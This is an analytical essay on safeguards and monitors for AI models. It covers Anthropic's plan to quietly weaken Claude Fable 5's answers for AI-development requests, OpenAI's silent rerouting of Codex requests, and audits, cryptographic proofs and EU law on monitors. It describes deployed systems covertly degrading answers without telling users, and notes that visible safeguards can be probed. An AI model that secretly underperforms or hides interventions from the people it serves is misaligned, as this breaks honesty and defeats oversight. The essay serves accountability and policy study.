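Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners, plus extra safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice when this happened.

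Anthropic planned different safeguards for people who were building frontier language models, for example by designing training infrastructure or specialised chips. It described them in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document that sets out the model's tests and risks. Anthropic originally wrote, in a passage that Ready drew attention to, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The methods included prompt modification (changing the text the model receives), steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

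Anthropic (2026) explains in the revised system card that it worries about speeding up rival developers who lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious that risk is. Its terms already forbid customers from building competing models with Claude, and automatic enforcement avoids helping those most willing to break the terms. Anthropic calls the detectors classifiers and does not say in that passage whether they read activations or text. The steering acted on activations, but the trigger may not have been an activation monitor. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which suggests that it is hard to weaken a model at one task in a controlled way.

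Critics objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes several of their responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, spoke of "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai said Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become less equal. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was worried for people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

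Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply equally to visible restrictions. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises an objection that bears directly on auditing. It points out that, under Claude's constitution, the model should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguards worked against this from outside the model. An auditor who tested Claude alone might have found it fully open about its limits, even though users of the deployed system would still have received weakened answers without being told.

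Anthropic backed down the day after the release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that starting that week, flagged requests would always fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to match. The restriction stayed, and a spokesperson added a national security reason for it, saying the company does not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

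*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company also explained why it had chosen secrecy. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but it did not withdraw the technical argument. It told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

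How many more is unclear, because Anthropic published no figures for the visible version of this safeguard. Its other visible safeguards were broad. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks, met a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. These tasks are much more technical than ordinary traffic, so the figure is a poor guide to what most users experience. The biology classifier also started out very broad, but Anthropic narrowed it within two months while keeping it visible. Anthropic said that starting broad had brought the release forward by weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported further adjustments in September. This evidence suggests that secrecy helped Anthropic release sooner more than it produced a lasting gain in precision.

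Secrecy was also bad for people whose answers the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that 5% of Fable 5's ordinary answers are poor (an invented figure) and that all 300 weakened answers in a million are poor too. The safeguards would then have caused only 0.6% of about 50,300 poor answers. A researcher who blamed them for a poor answer would almost certainly be wrong, but would have no way to find out.

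### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had a similar problem four months earlier, though it had not announced that it would hide anything. When it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) warned that OpenAI might automatically route requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2, and told users how to report mistakes. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, adds that classifier-based monitors would look for suspicious activity and might affect legitimate developers while OpenAI calibrated them.

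Users therefore knew that rerouting was possible, but Codex did not reliably tell them when it happened. On 12 February, a subscriber noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The subscriber posted the result as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). According to a later comment on that post, the rerouting returned even for a user with a verified identity. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of false triggers and quoted a plan to add notices throughout Codex. Users also attributed some flags to a bug that had caught harmless accounts.

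To users, this rerouting looked much like the steering Anthropic had planned for Fable 5. The difference matters to an auditor because the log entry for a rerouted answer named the model that produced it. A steered answer comes from the expected model, so its log entry would look normal.

OpenAI now notifies users when it checks a request. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, Codex users see a message that a request needs additional safety checks. If the request passes, the answer continues. Otherwise, they see "This content can't be shown". Users can retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently, though only for this retry control. OpenAI also says a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

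Wrongful flags have continued. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) summarises a November report by 404 Media that some Codex users had received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been reverse engineering Samsung television software. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said that a fix was coming. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a subscriber who had been told of the accusation had to ask which request had caused it and which policy that request had supposedly broken.

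### What each disclosure gives away

A company can disclose that it intervened, the category of risk, the specific reason, or the monitor itself. The table shows what affected users could learn in these cases. Neither company published its monitor.

| Safeguard | That it intervened | Category of risk | Particular reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on AI development, at launch | No | No | No |
| Fable 5 on AI development, after the reversal | Yes | Through the API | No |
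| Codex, February 2026 | In the logs | No | No |
| Codex, as of GPT-5.6 | Yes | In older messages only | No |

The doctor most needs to know that a safeguard intervened. The doctor can then stop relying on the answer, call a toxicologist, or object. Anthropic argues that this same disclosure has a drawback, because it helps people probe the safeguard.

A company can also make repeated probing harder instead of hiding the result. When an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may check all of that account's requests for a while, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. This also affects security researchers, who send many risky-looking requests as part of honest work.

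Naming the category carries much less risk. Someone who asks about a poison already knows that the subject is sensitive, so an attacker learns very little from the word "biology" in a notice. The doctor learns that a safeguard was responsible, not a fault in the hospital's software. OpenAI's older messages named cybersecurity or biological risk, while the newer one refers only to "additional safety checks". The change is worse for users and has no obvious security benefit.

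Giving the doctor the particular reason for a decision conflicts directly with security, because the same explanation would show a dishonest user what was missing. An ordinary probe hardly raises this conflict, since the company has no such explanation to withhold. The company can publish the scope of its rule instead. Anthropic named virology, toxicology and molecular design as subjects that Fable 5 still hands over. A hospital can plan around that list, and the list does not reveal which patterns in a text the classifier responds to.

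Publishing the monitor itself, with its weights and thresholds, would barely help the doctor but could greatly help an attacker, who could study a copy without the company noticing. Activation monitors are a partial exception, because a probe's weights are useless without the model's activations, which outsiders cannot obtain if the model is closed. For the same reason, an auditor would need access to the activations as well as the weights.

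An outline of the design is much safer to publish. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* outlines the design for Claude Opus 5, which uses a probe followed by a second model. Readers can't predict any score from this outline, but auditors can use it to identify which components to ask about.

### Confidential audits and published rates

A company can show its monitor to an auditor who promises to keep it secret. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see inside a system, and that technical, physical and legal precautions can limit the security risk. An auditor with such access could replay the doctor's question, measure false alarms among hospital staff, and inspect any steering vector and its strength. A company may resist by claiming trade secrets, but EU law allows an authority or a court to weigh that claim.

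Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test its models, including versions without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in its release decisions. Outsiders also attack its cybersecurity safeguards to find weaknesses. This work helps establish how dangerous a model is and how well the safeguards hold, but it doesn't measure how many doctors the safeguards wrongly block.

The auditor would also have to examine the whole system as it runs. Forethought warns that a company can switch hidden interventions on and off quickly and could aim them at one political party or even one person. An inspection in May would miss an intervention that began in June, so the auditor has to sample cases from live traffic. The doctor and the public would still have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

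As a more modest first step, Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that depend on the user or the request. An employee who discovered one would then have clear grounds to report it. Companies could also write "system specs", which would apply the standards now written for the model to the whole deployed system. Forethought considers these promises weak protection and wants outside verification to follow.

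A developer could also publish error rates while keeping the weights secret. The figures that Anthropic released about Fable 5 are not quite error rates. The 0.03% estimate includes all interventions, whether or not they were justified. Anthropic also reported an 85% cut in biology handoffs after retraining the classifier, but that figure is relative, so it could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%.

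If interventions are visible, outsiders can measure false alarms without access to the monitor. If an auditor sends about 10,000 independent harmless requests of the relevant kind and none leads to a handoff, the auditor can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.03%. With hidden steering, the auditor would have to judge the quality of 10,000 answers and guess why the weak ones were weak. Even in the visible case, the auditor may need the company's cooperation, since thousands of questions about poisons from one account could trigger extra checks.

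### Proofs that reveal nothing about the monitor

Cryptography offers a way to prove that a company applied the monitor it declared while keeping that monitor secret. Kroll and colleagues proposed this for automated decisions in general. The company first publishes a commitment:

c = H(M, r)

M is the monitor with its weights and thresholds, r is a long random number, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string. The string does not reveal M in practice, and the company cannot later substitute another monitor, because finding one that produces the same c is practically impossible. If the doctor objects to a decision, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement would be:

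*The company knows an M and an r such that H(M, r) = c, and M applied to input x gives decision d.*

The doctor knows the question and the decision, and software can check the proof without access to the weights. This secures what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the company fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, so it could not have lowered the threshold after seeing who was asking. But if x includes instructions or files that the doctor has never seen, the doctor also needs some assurance that they were genuine.

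Activation monitors make the proof much harder. If the company proved only the probe's calculation, it could start from an activation that the doctor's question never produced. The proof must also cover the model's calculation, which involves billions of weights instead of the probe's few hundred thousand. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 500 flagged requests would take 125 hours of computing. A company could do this for contested decisions but not for all its traffic, and larger models would need more computing. Proof systems also usually replace a model's arithmetic with whole-number approximations, so a score very close to the threshold could cross it.

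The same technique can certify an error rate. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) describes a method in which a company commits to its model and training data, then proves the result of any calculation an auditor requests. An operator could use this method to prove that its committed monitor flagged exactly 3 of an auditor's 10,000 harmless requests. The public would not have to trust the company's arithmetic, but it would still need to know who chose the 10,000 requests.

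A proof does not show that the monitor works well. A monitor that flagged every question containing the word "dose" would pass, provided the company had committed to it. The doctor would learn that the company had followed its procedure, but not the reason for the decision. Giving the doctor a proof also discloses that a safeguard intervened, so it cannot satisfy a company that wants to hide the intervention.

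A user who receives a quietly weakened answer would also not know to ask for a proof. For an audit to cover such cases, the company would have to commit to a record of every answer, including any steering, before an auditor picked some at random and demanded proofs. If the company had secretly steered 0.03% of its answers, the auditor would need to pick about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of including a steered one. At 15 minutes per proof, this would take about 2,500 hours of computing. The auditor would also need copies of the answers from users. Otherwise, a company that altered an answer could commit to a record of a different one.

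## Whether EU law demands reasons or only records

The four views disagree about what the law requires, whether anyone can reconstruct a decision, whether the reasons given for it are true, and whether contesting it changes the outcome. The law comes first because it limits a company's choices. If a company must explain a decision to the person it affects, it needs more than measured error rates. It also cannot intervene in secret if it must disclose the decision.

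The three most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which covers AI systems and the models behind them; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data; and the Digital Services Act, which covers online services that carry or store what their users post. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the AI Act partly on the ground that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. But most duties in the Act concern records, testing and supervision.

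The hospital doctor uses a general chat assistant, which the AI Act regulates lightly. The Act's stricter rules apply in a second invented case, in which a town council uses an AI assistant to assess applications for housing benefit and an activation monitor flags those that seem deceptive. One application scores 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, and a caseworker rejects it.

### Which monitors count as high-risk

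A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Annex I lists product safety laws, for example on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment.

The council's assistant falls under Annex III. The council probably could not avoid this by arguing that the monitor is a separate module and only sorts applications. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, the Commission would assess connected AI systems as a whole, so splitting a system into modules does not avoid the high-risk label. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but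 never systems that profile people, and scoring applicants for deceptiveness is profiling.

"Safety component" is a harder term. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) redefined it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower, but a monitor that withholds help with poisons fits it very well.

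Such a monitor still doesn't make a chat assistant high-risk, because Annex I doesn't cover chat assistants. The same monitor in a talking toy would be a safety component of a regulated product, and the toy would be high-risk if it needed a third-party assessment. A manufacturer can't avoid this by calling the monitor a convenience feature. The regulation excludes components used solely for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency, but not if their failure would endanger health and safety.

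The Commission's guidance on these questions is still a draft. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the draft is dated 19 May 2026 and the final version is planned for the end of 2026. The chapter on products, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), therefore predates the new definition. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft gives "safety component" its own meaning under the AI Act, independent of its meaning in other product laws. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

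The monitors that Google and Anthropic have described guard general-purpose models. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to assess and mitigate that risk, and a monitor for weapons requests is one way to do so. The Act does not require the company to explain individual blocks to users.

### What the logging duties leave open

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*. The same article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its release, and monitor how it operates in use.

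The Act does not list the data that a log must contain, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. On a minimal reading, the council's system could record only the time and the word "flagged". On a fuller reading, the log also needs the score, the threshold and the versions of the model and monitor, because without them nobody could trace how the system worked or notice that the monitor was out of date. The fuller reading fits the stated purposes better. But legislators did name fields for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. A company could argue that legislators would have named fields for other systems too if they had wanted them.

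Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep these logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. An applicant who is rejected in January and learns in August that others had the same trouble may find that the council has lawfully deleted the record. Data protection law can also be a reason to delete the logs, since they contain people's applications.

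The limit to logs under a deployer's control matters when another company runs the monitor. The council may hold only the word "flagged", while the score is on the model company's servers. A revised Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The supplier of a monitor would therefore have to share what the council's provider needs for its logs and instructions, but the council is not a party to that agreement.

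Technical standards could settle which fields a log needs, because a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. So the planned European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that was still a draft in 2025, would create the presumption only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

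### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 comes closer to requiring reasons. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state its accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Lawyers can read "interpret" in two ways. In the weaker sense, caseworkers can interpret a score of 0.83 if they know how often such flags are wrong and for whom. In the stronger sense, they must know what in the application produced the score. The words "where applicable" favour the weaker sense, because they suggest that some lawful systems cannot provide an explanation. The weaker sense is close to the view that a monitor is a measuring instrument, and it makes published error rates a legal matter. If only 14% of a monitor's flags are correct, as in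 the earlier example with rare harm, instructions that omit this figure would hardly help a caseworker use the score appropriately.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The council's caseworker therefore needs real power to approve a flagged application. But Article 14 does not require a person to review every flag. It requires that kind of review only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

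A monitor that aborts an answer before the next token leaves no time for anyone to overrule it. A provider could argue that Article 14 makes oversight proportionate to the risk and the context, and that staff can reverse the block later or switch the monitor off. That seems reasonable for a delayed benefit application, but it would be less convincing for a system that sorts emergency patients, which Annex III also lists.

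### Monitoring after release and serious incidents

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance over the system's lifetime. This duty is relevant to Duan's finding that fine-tuning a model damaged the probes that read it. A provider that fine-tuned the council's assistant and never retested the monitor would struggle to show that it had analysed performance. Logs do not show which flags were wrong, so the provider also needs reviewed cases. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template.

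Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. For the council's monitor, an incident could be flagging speakers of one language far more often than others, which a simple count of flags could reveal.

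Causes matter more if the harm happens to one person. Investigators would want to run the same application again with and without the monitor. Article 73 protects their ability to do this. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company could break this rule with good intentions if it retrained a faulty probe on the day of the complaint and deleted the old one.

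### The right to an explanation, and when it starts

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must give a "clear and meaningful" account of what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were.

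The housing applicant qualifies, but the doctor does not because a general chat assistant is not on the list. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that the right also does not cover AI safety components in critical infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A person cut off by a monitor in a power company's control system would therefore have no claim under Article 86, even though the system is high-risk.

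It is uncertain how much the council must tell the applicant. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes a broad view in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants the explanation to include the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome, in enough detail for the person to recognise a breach of the law and complain. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. On a narrower reading, Article 86 concerns the decision and the system's role in it, so the council could write that a monitor flagged the application, the caseworker checked it, and three months of rent payments were missing from the file.

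The narrower reading is closer to the law's wording, but it still requires more than a log. If the caseworker rejected the application only because the score was 0.83, then the score is the main element of the decision, and quoting it would explain nothing to the applicant. The council would have to find out what produced the score or have someone decide the case on grounds they can state.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that this excludes every case covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation, whereas Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* calls the two rights cumulative. BEUC's reading is closer to the text. On that reading, Article 86 is most useful for decisions in which a person takes a real part, because the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated ones. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects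 Article 86 to have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

The date on which the right starts is also less clear than it looks. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were late. The new dates appear in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*:

| Provisions | Annex III systems | Annex I products |
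|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, keeps its original date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) supports this reading in general terms, since it finds that the regulation changed only the dates it specifically addressed.

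The right may cover few systems so far, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also contains a transitional rule for high-risk systems already in use when the postponed duties begin. The Act as a whole will apply to their operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Someone who asks for an explanation today could cite the start date of Article 86, but the deployer could cite the transitional rule and seems to have the better argument.

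The council would have until 2 August 2030 at the latest, because systems meant for public authorities must comply by then even if nobody redesigns them. The deadline could come sooner if retraining a monitor counts as a significant change. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that further units of the same system are exempt from the new duties as long as its design remains unchanged, but that all the duties apply after a significant change. Neither condition makes clear what happens when a company replaces a probe's weights but keeps its structure, which monitor developers often do.

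### What the authorities can demand

For general-purpose models, the Act relies on powers of inspection. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if systemic risks need investigating, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

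A company would have a weak objection under Article 91 if it argued that a probe is attached to the model and is not part of it. The company relies on the probe to mitigate systemic risk, and the Commission can't assess the mitigation without information about the probe. The objection is somewhat stronger under Article 92, which provides for access to the model. But Article 92 also lets the AI Office discuss a company's internal safeguards with it before asking for access, and the "appropriate technical means" could include the activations that an auditor needs to rerun a probe. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

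Regulation 2026/1744 gave the AI Office more direct power over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include the chat assistants of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Office now supervises these systems and can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," them and to retain data and documents. It can also question staff during an inspection, appoint outside auditors, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

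This is the only provision in the Act under which someone could demand an explanation of how a chat assistant's monitor works. But the AI Office can use it only to enforce the Act's duties, and few of those apply to an ordinary chat assistant. For example, the assistant must disclose that it is an AI, but not that a monitor has sent a question to a weaker model. The doctor could complain to the authorities under Article 85, but the company may have broken no rule.

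One new rule may encourage companies to use monitors. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, list content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must follow the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider would show this with test results and records of reported misuse, and would not have to explain why a monitor stopped a particular image.

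### Data protection law

The GDPR covers some decisions that the AI Act does not. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

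A decision made by a cascade that ends in a language model is still solely automated, however good the reasons the model generates. Only human involvement can change that, and the Court of Justice has made it hard for token human involvement to count.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying a loan, and a bank then refused her one. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

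The same gap can exist between a monitor and its reviewer. Suppose that the council's caseworkers reject 97 of every 100 flagged applications and 10 of every 100 others (invented figures). They seem to draw strongly on the flag, although the Court set no numerical test for this. If they do, the applicant could treat the score of 0.83 as the decision. The figures do not prove it, since a very accurate monitor would produce the same pattern even if the caseworkers ignored the flag. Hiding or reversing the flag, as with a model reviewer, would show whether the caseworkers follow it.

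It is doubtful that a blocked chat request affects someone significantly enough. A weaker answer to one question usually has no lasting effect, although the doctor could argue that a delay during an overdose is different. Losing an account is a stronger case, particularly for people who need it to earn a living. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud as automated decisions because human involvement was little more than symbolic. The Codex users who lost their accounts over "cyber abuse" might be able to make a similar argument.

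Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data even when no significant decision has been made about them. In the Nowak case (C-434/16), the Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. A harm score stored with the doctor's account seems very similar to those comments, so the doctor could probably obtain the 0.70 score if the company had kept it. The score would confirm that a monitor had acted on the question, but not why.

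### What the Court expects of an explanation

The ruling most relevant to monitors is Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), from February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR gave her a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. BEUC argues that the same standard should govern Article 86 of the AI Act, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve the same purpose.

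The Court also ruled that a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is an intelligible explanation. A company that gave the doctor all 188,416 weights of a linear probe would therefore still break the law. The Court suggested that it could be enough, for example, to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

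An operator can produce that kind of explanation by editing the text and scoring it again, as an auditor could with the doctor's question. Suppose the applicant's file has a three-month gap in rent payments, and the council's provider runs it again with a note that the landlord had waived the rent. If the score falls from 0.83 to 0.58, the council can write that the unexplained gap raised the score above the threshold of 0.80, which tells the applicant what to correct. This method works only if someone has kept the application, the model and the monitor, so the explanation depends on a good record.

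On the more likely reading of "actually applied", tested changes are enough if the company has looked for the obvious alternatives. A stricter reading would require all the principles behind a score. The gap in rent payments may have mattered, but so may turns of phrase that reveal the applicant's native language, and a company that tests only the rent will report only the rent. But no operator of an ordinary probe could meet the stricter requirement at present, because nobody knows all those principles. The Court's own example supports the more lenient reading, although it came from credit scoring, where the data are a limited set of facts about a person, whereas free text can be changed in unlimited ways.

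Trade secrets do not defeat the right. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally refused access when it would endanger a trade secret. A company could show a monitor's weights and thresholds to a judge in confidence and tell the applicant only what effect the missing rent had, which would meet much of the case for secrecy. A company that fears attackers more than competitors needs a law restricting the right on grounds such as public security. Article 23 of the GDPR allows governments to pass such laws.

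Regulation 2026/1744 did not change these GDPR rights, but the Commission has proposed changes to them in another part of the same package, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 19 November 2025. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026) describes these amendments as being on a separate, slower track in mid-2026. Under the proposal, companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, and they could refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. The second change could affect people who contest a block, since a company might claim that they wanted the information for a lawsuit or to evade the monitor.

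### Whether a blocked request needs a statement of reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act contains the plainest duty to give reasons. It applies to hosting services, which store information at users' request. When a hosting service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must send a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, the rule the service relied on, whether it used automated means and how the user can object.

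It is debatable whether Article 17 covers a blocked chat request. It may, because a chat assistant stores the user's messages and files, and the article includes partial suspension of the service. On the other hand, a block leaves the stored message in place and only withholds a new answer, which the user did not provide. The second argument is stronger for a single question such as the doctor's. The first becomes much stronger if the company suspends the account or removes a conversation that the user has published through a link. EU legislators evidently expect some overlap between the two laws, because Regulation 2026/1744 provides for AI systems that are themselves very large online platforms or search engines.

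If Article 17 applies, "our systems detected a policy violation" would not be specific enough. The subscriber who questioned a "cyber abuse" warning was asking OpenAI for roughly what Article 17 requires. A company can name the request and the rule without explaining the monitor, but a person or system must first match the request to the rule, which a score alone doesn't do.

### What a log can satisfy

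A good log satisfies some of these duties by itself, but most call for something more:

| Duty | What is needed beyond a good log |
|---|---|
| Logging (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Nothing |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Error rates and guidance on how to read the score |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A person who can overrule the monitor |
| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Reviewed cases, and a likely cause if someone comes to harm |
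| Powers of the Commission and AI Office (Articles 75a, 91 and 92) | Access to the system and answers to questions about it |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86 and GDPR Article 15) | An intelligible account of what led to the result |
| Statement of reasons (Digital Services Act, Article 17) | The facts and the rule behind the restriction |

On the most likely readings, none of these laws requires a company to explain what a monitor's activations or weights mean. The AI Office could order a company to explain its monitor, but the company could respond with the design, the training data, the test results and a demonstration. The law might still discourage opaque monitors in areas such as public benefits, where a deployer that can't give an understandable reason for a decision may have to make the decision another way.

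## What medical device rules ask when software blocks or defers

A doctor with a poisoned patient may have only minutes to act, far less than the weeks an applicant may wait for correction of a benefit claim that a monitor wrongly flagged. Medical device law deals with urgent harm of this kind, and regulators have long applied it to products whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. It therefore gives a good idea of what an authority asks for when the reasons for a product's output are unavailable.

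### When software becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The official guidance on software is MDCG 2019-11, named after the Medical Device Coordination Group of member states' regulators. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), the result depends almost entirely on the claimed purpose, not on how the software works. American law also uses the intended use as a test. A general chat assistant does not become a device under either law just because a doctor uses it on a ward.

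Device law therefore does not help the doctor in the hospital case as described so far. But if a company builds a "toxicology adviser" on the same model, with the same monitor and thresholds, and sells it to hospitals for treating overdoses, that company makes a medical device, and the product is meant to answer questions like the doctor's about a lethal dose.

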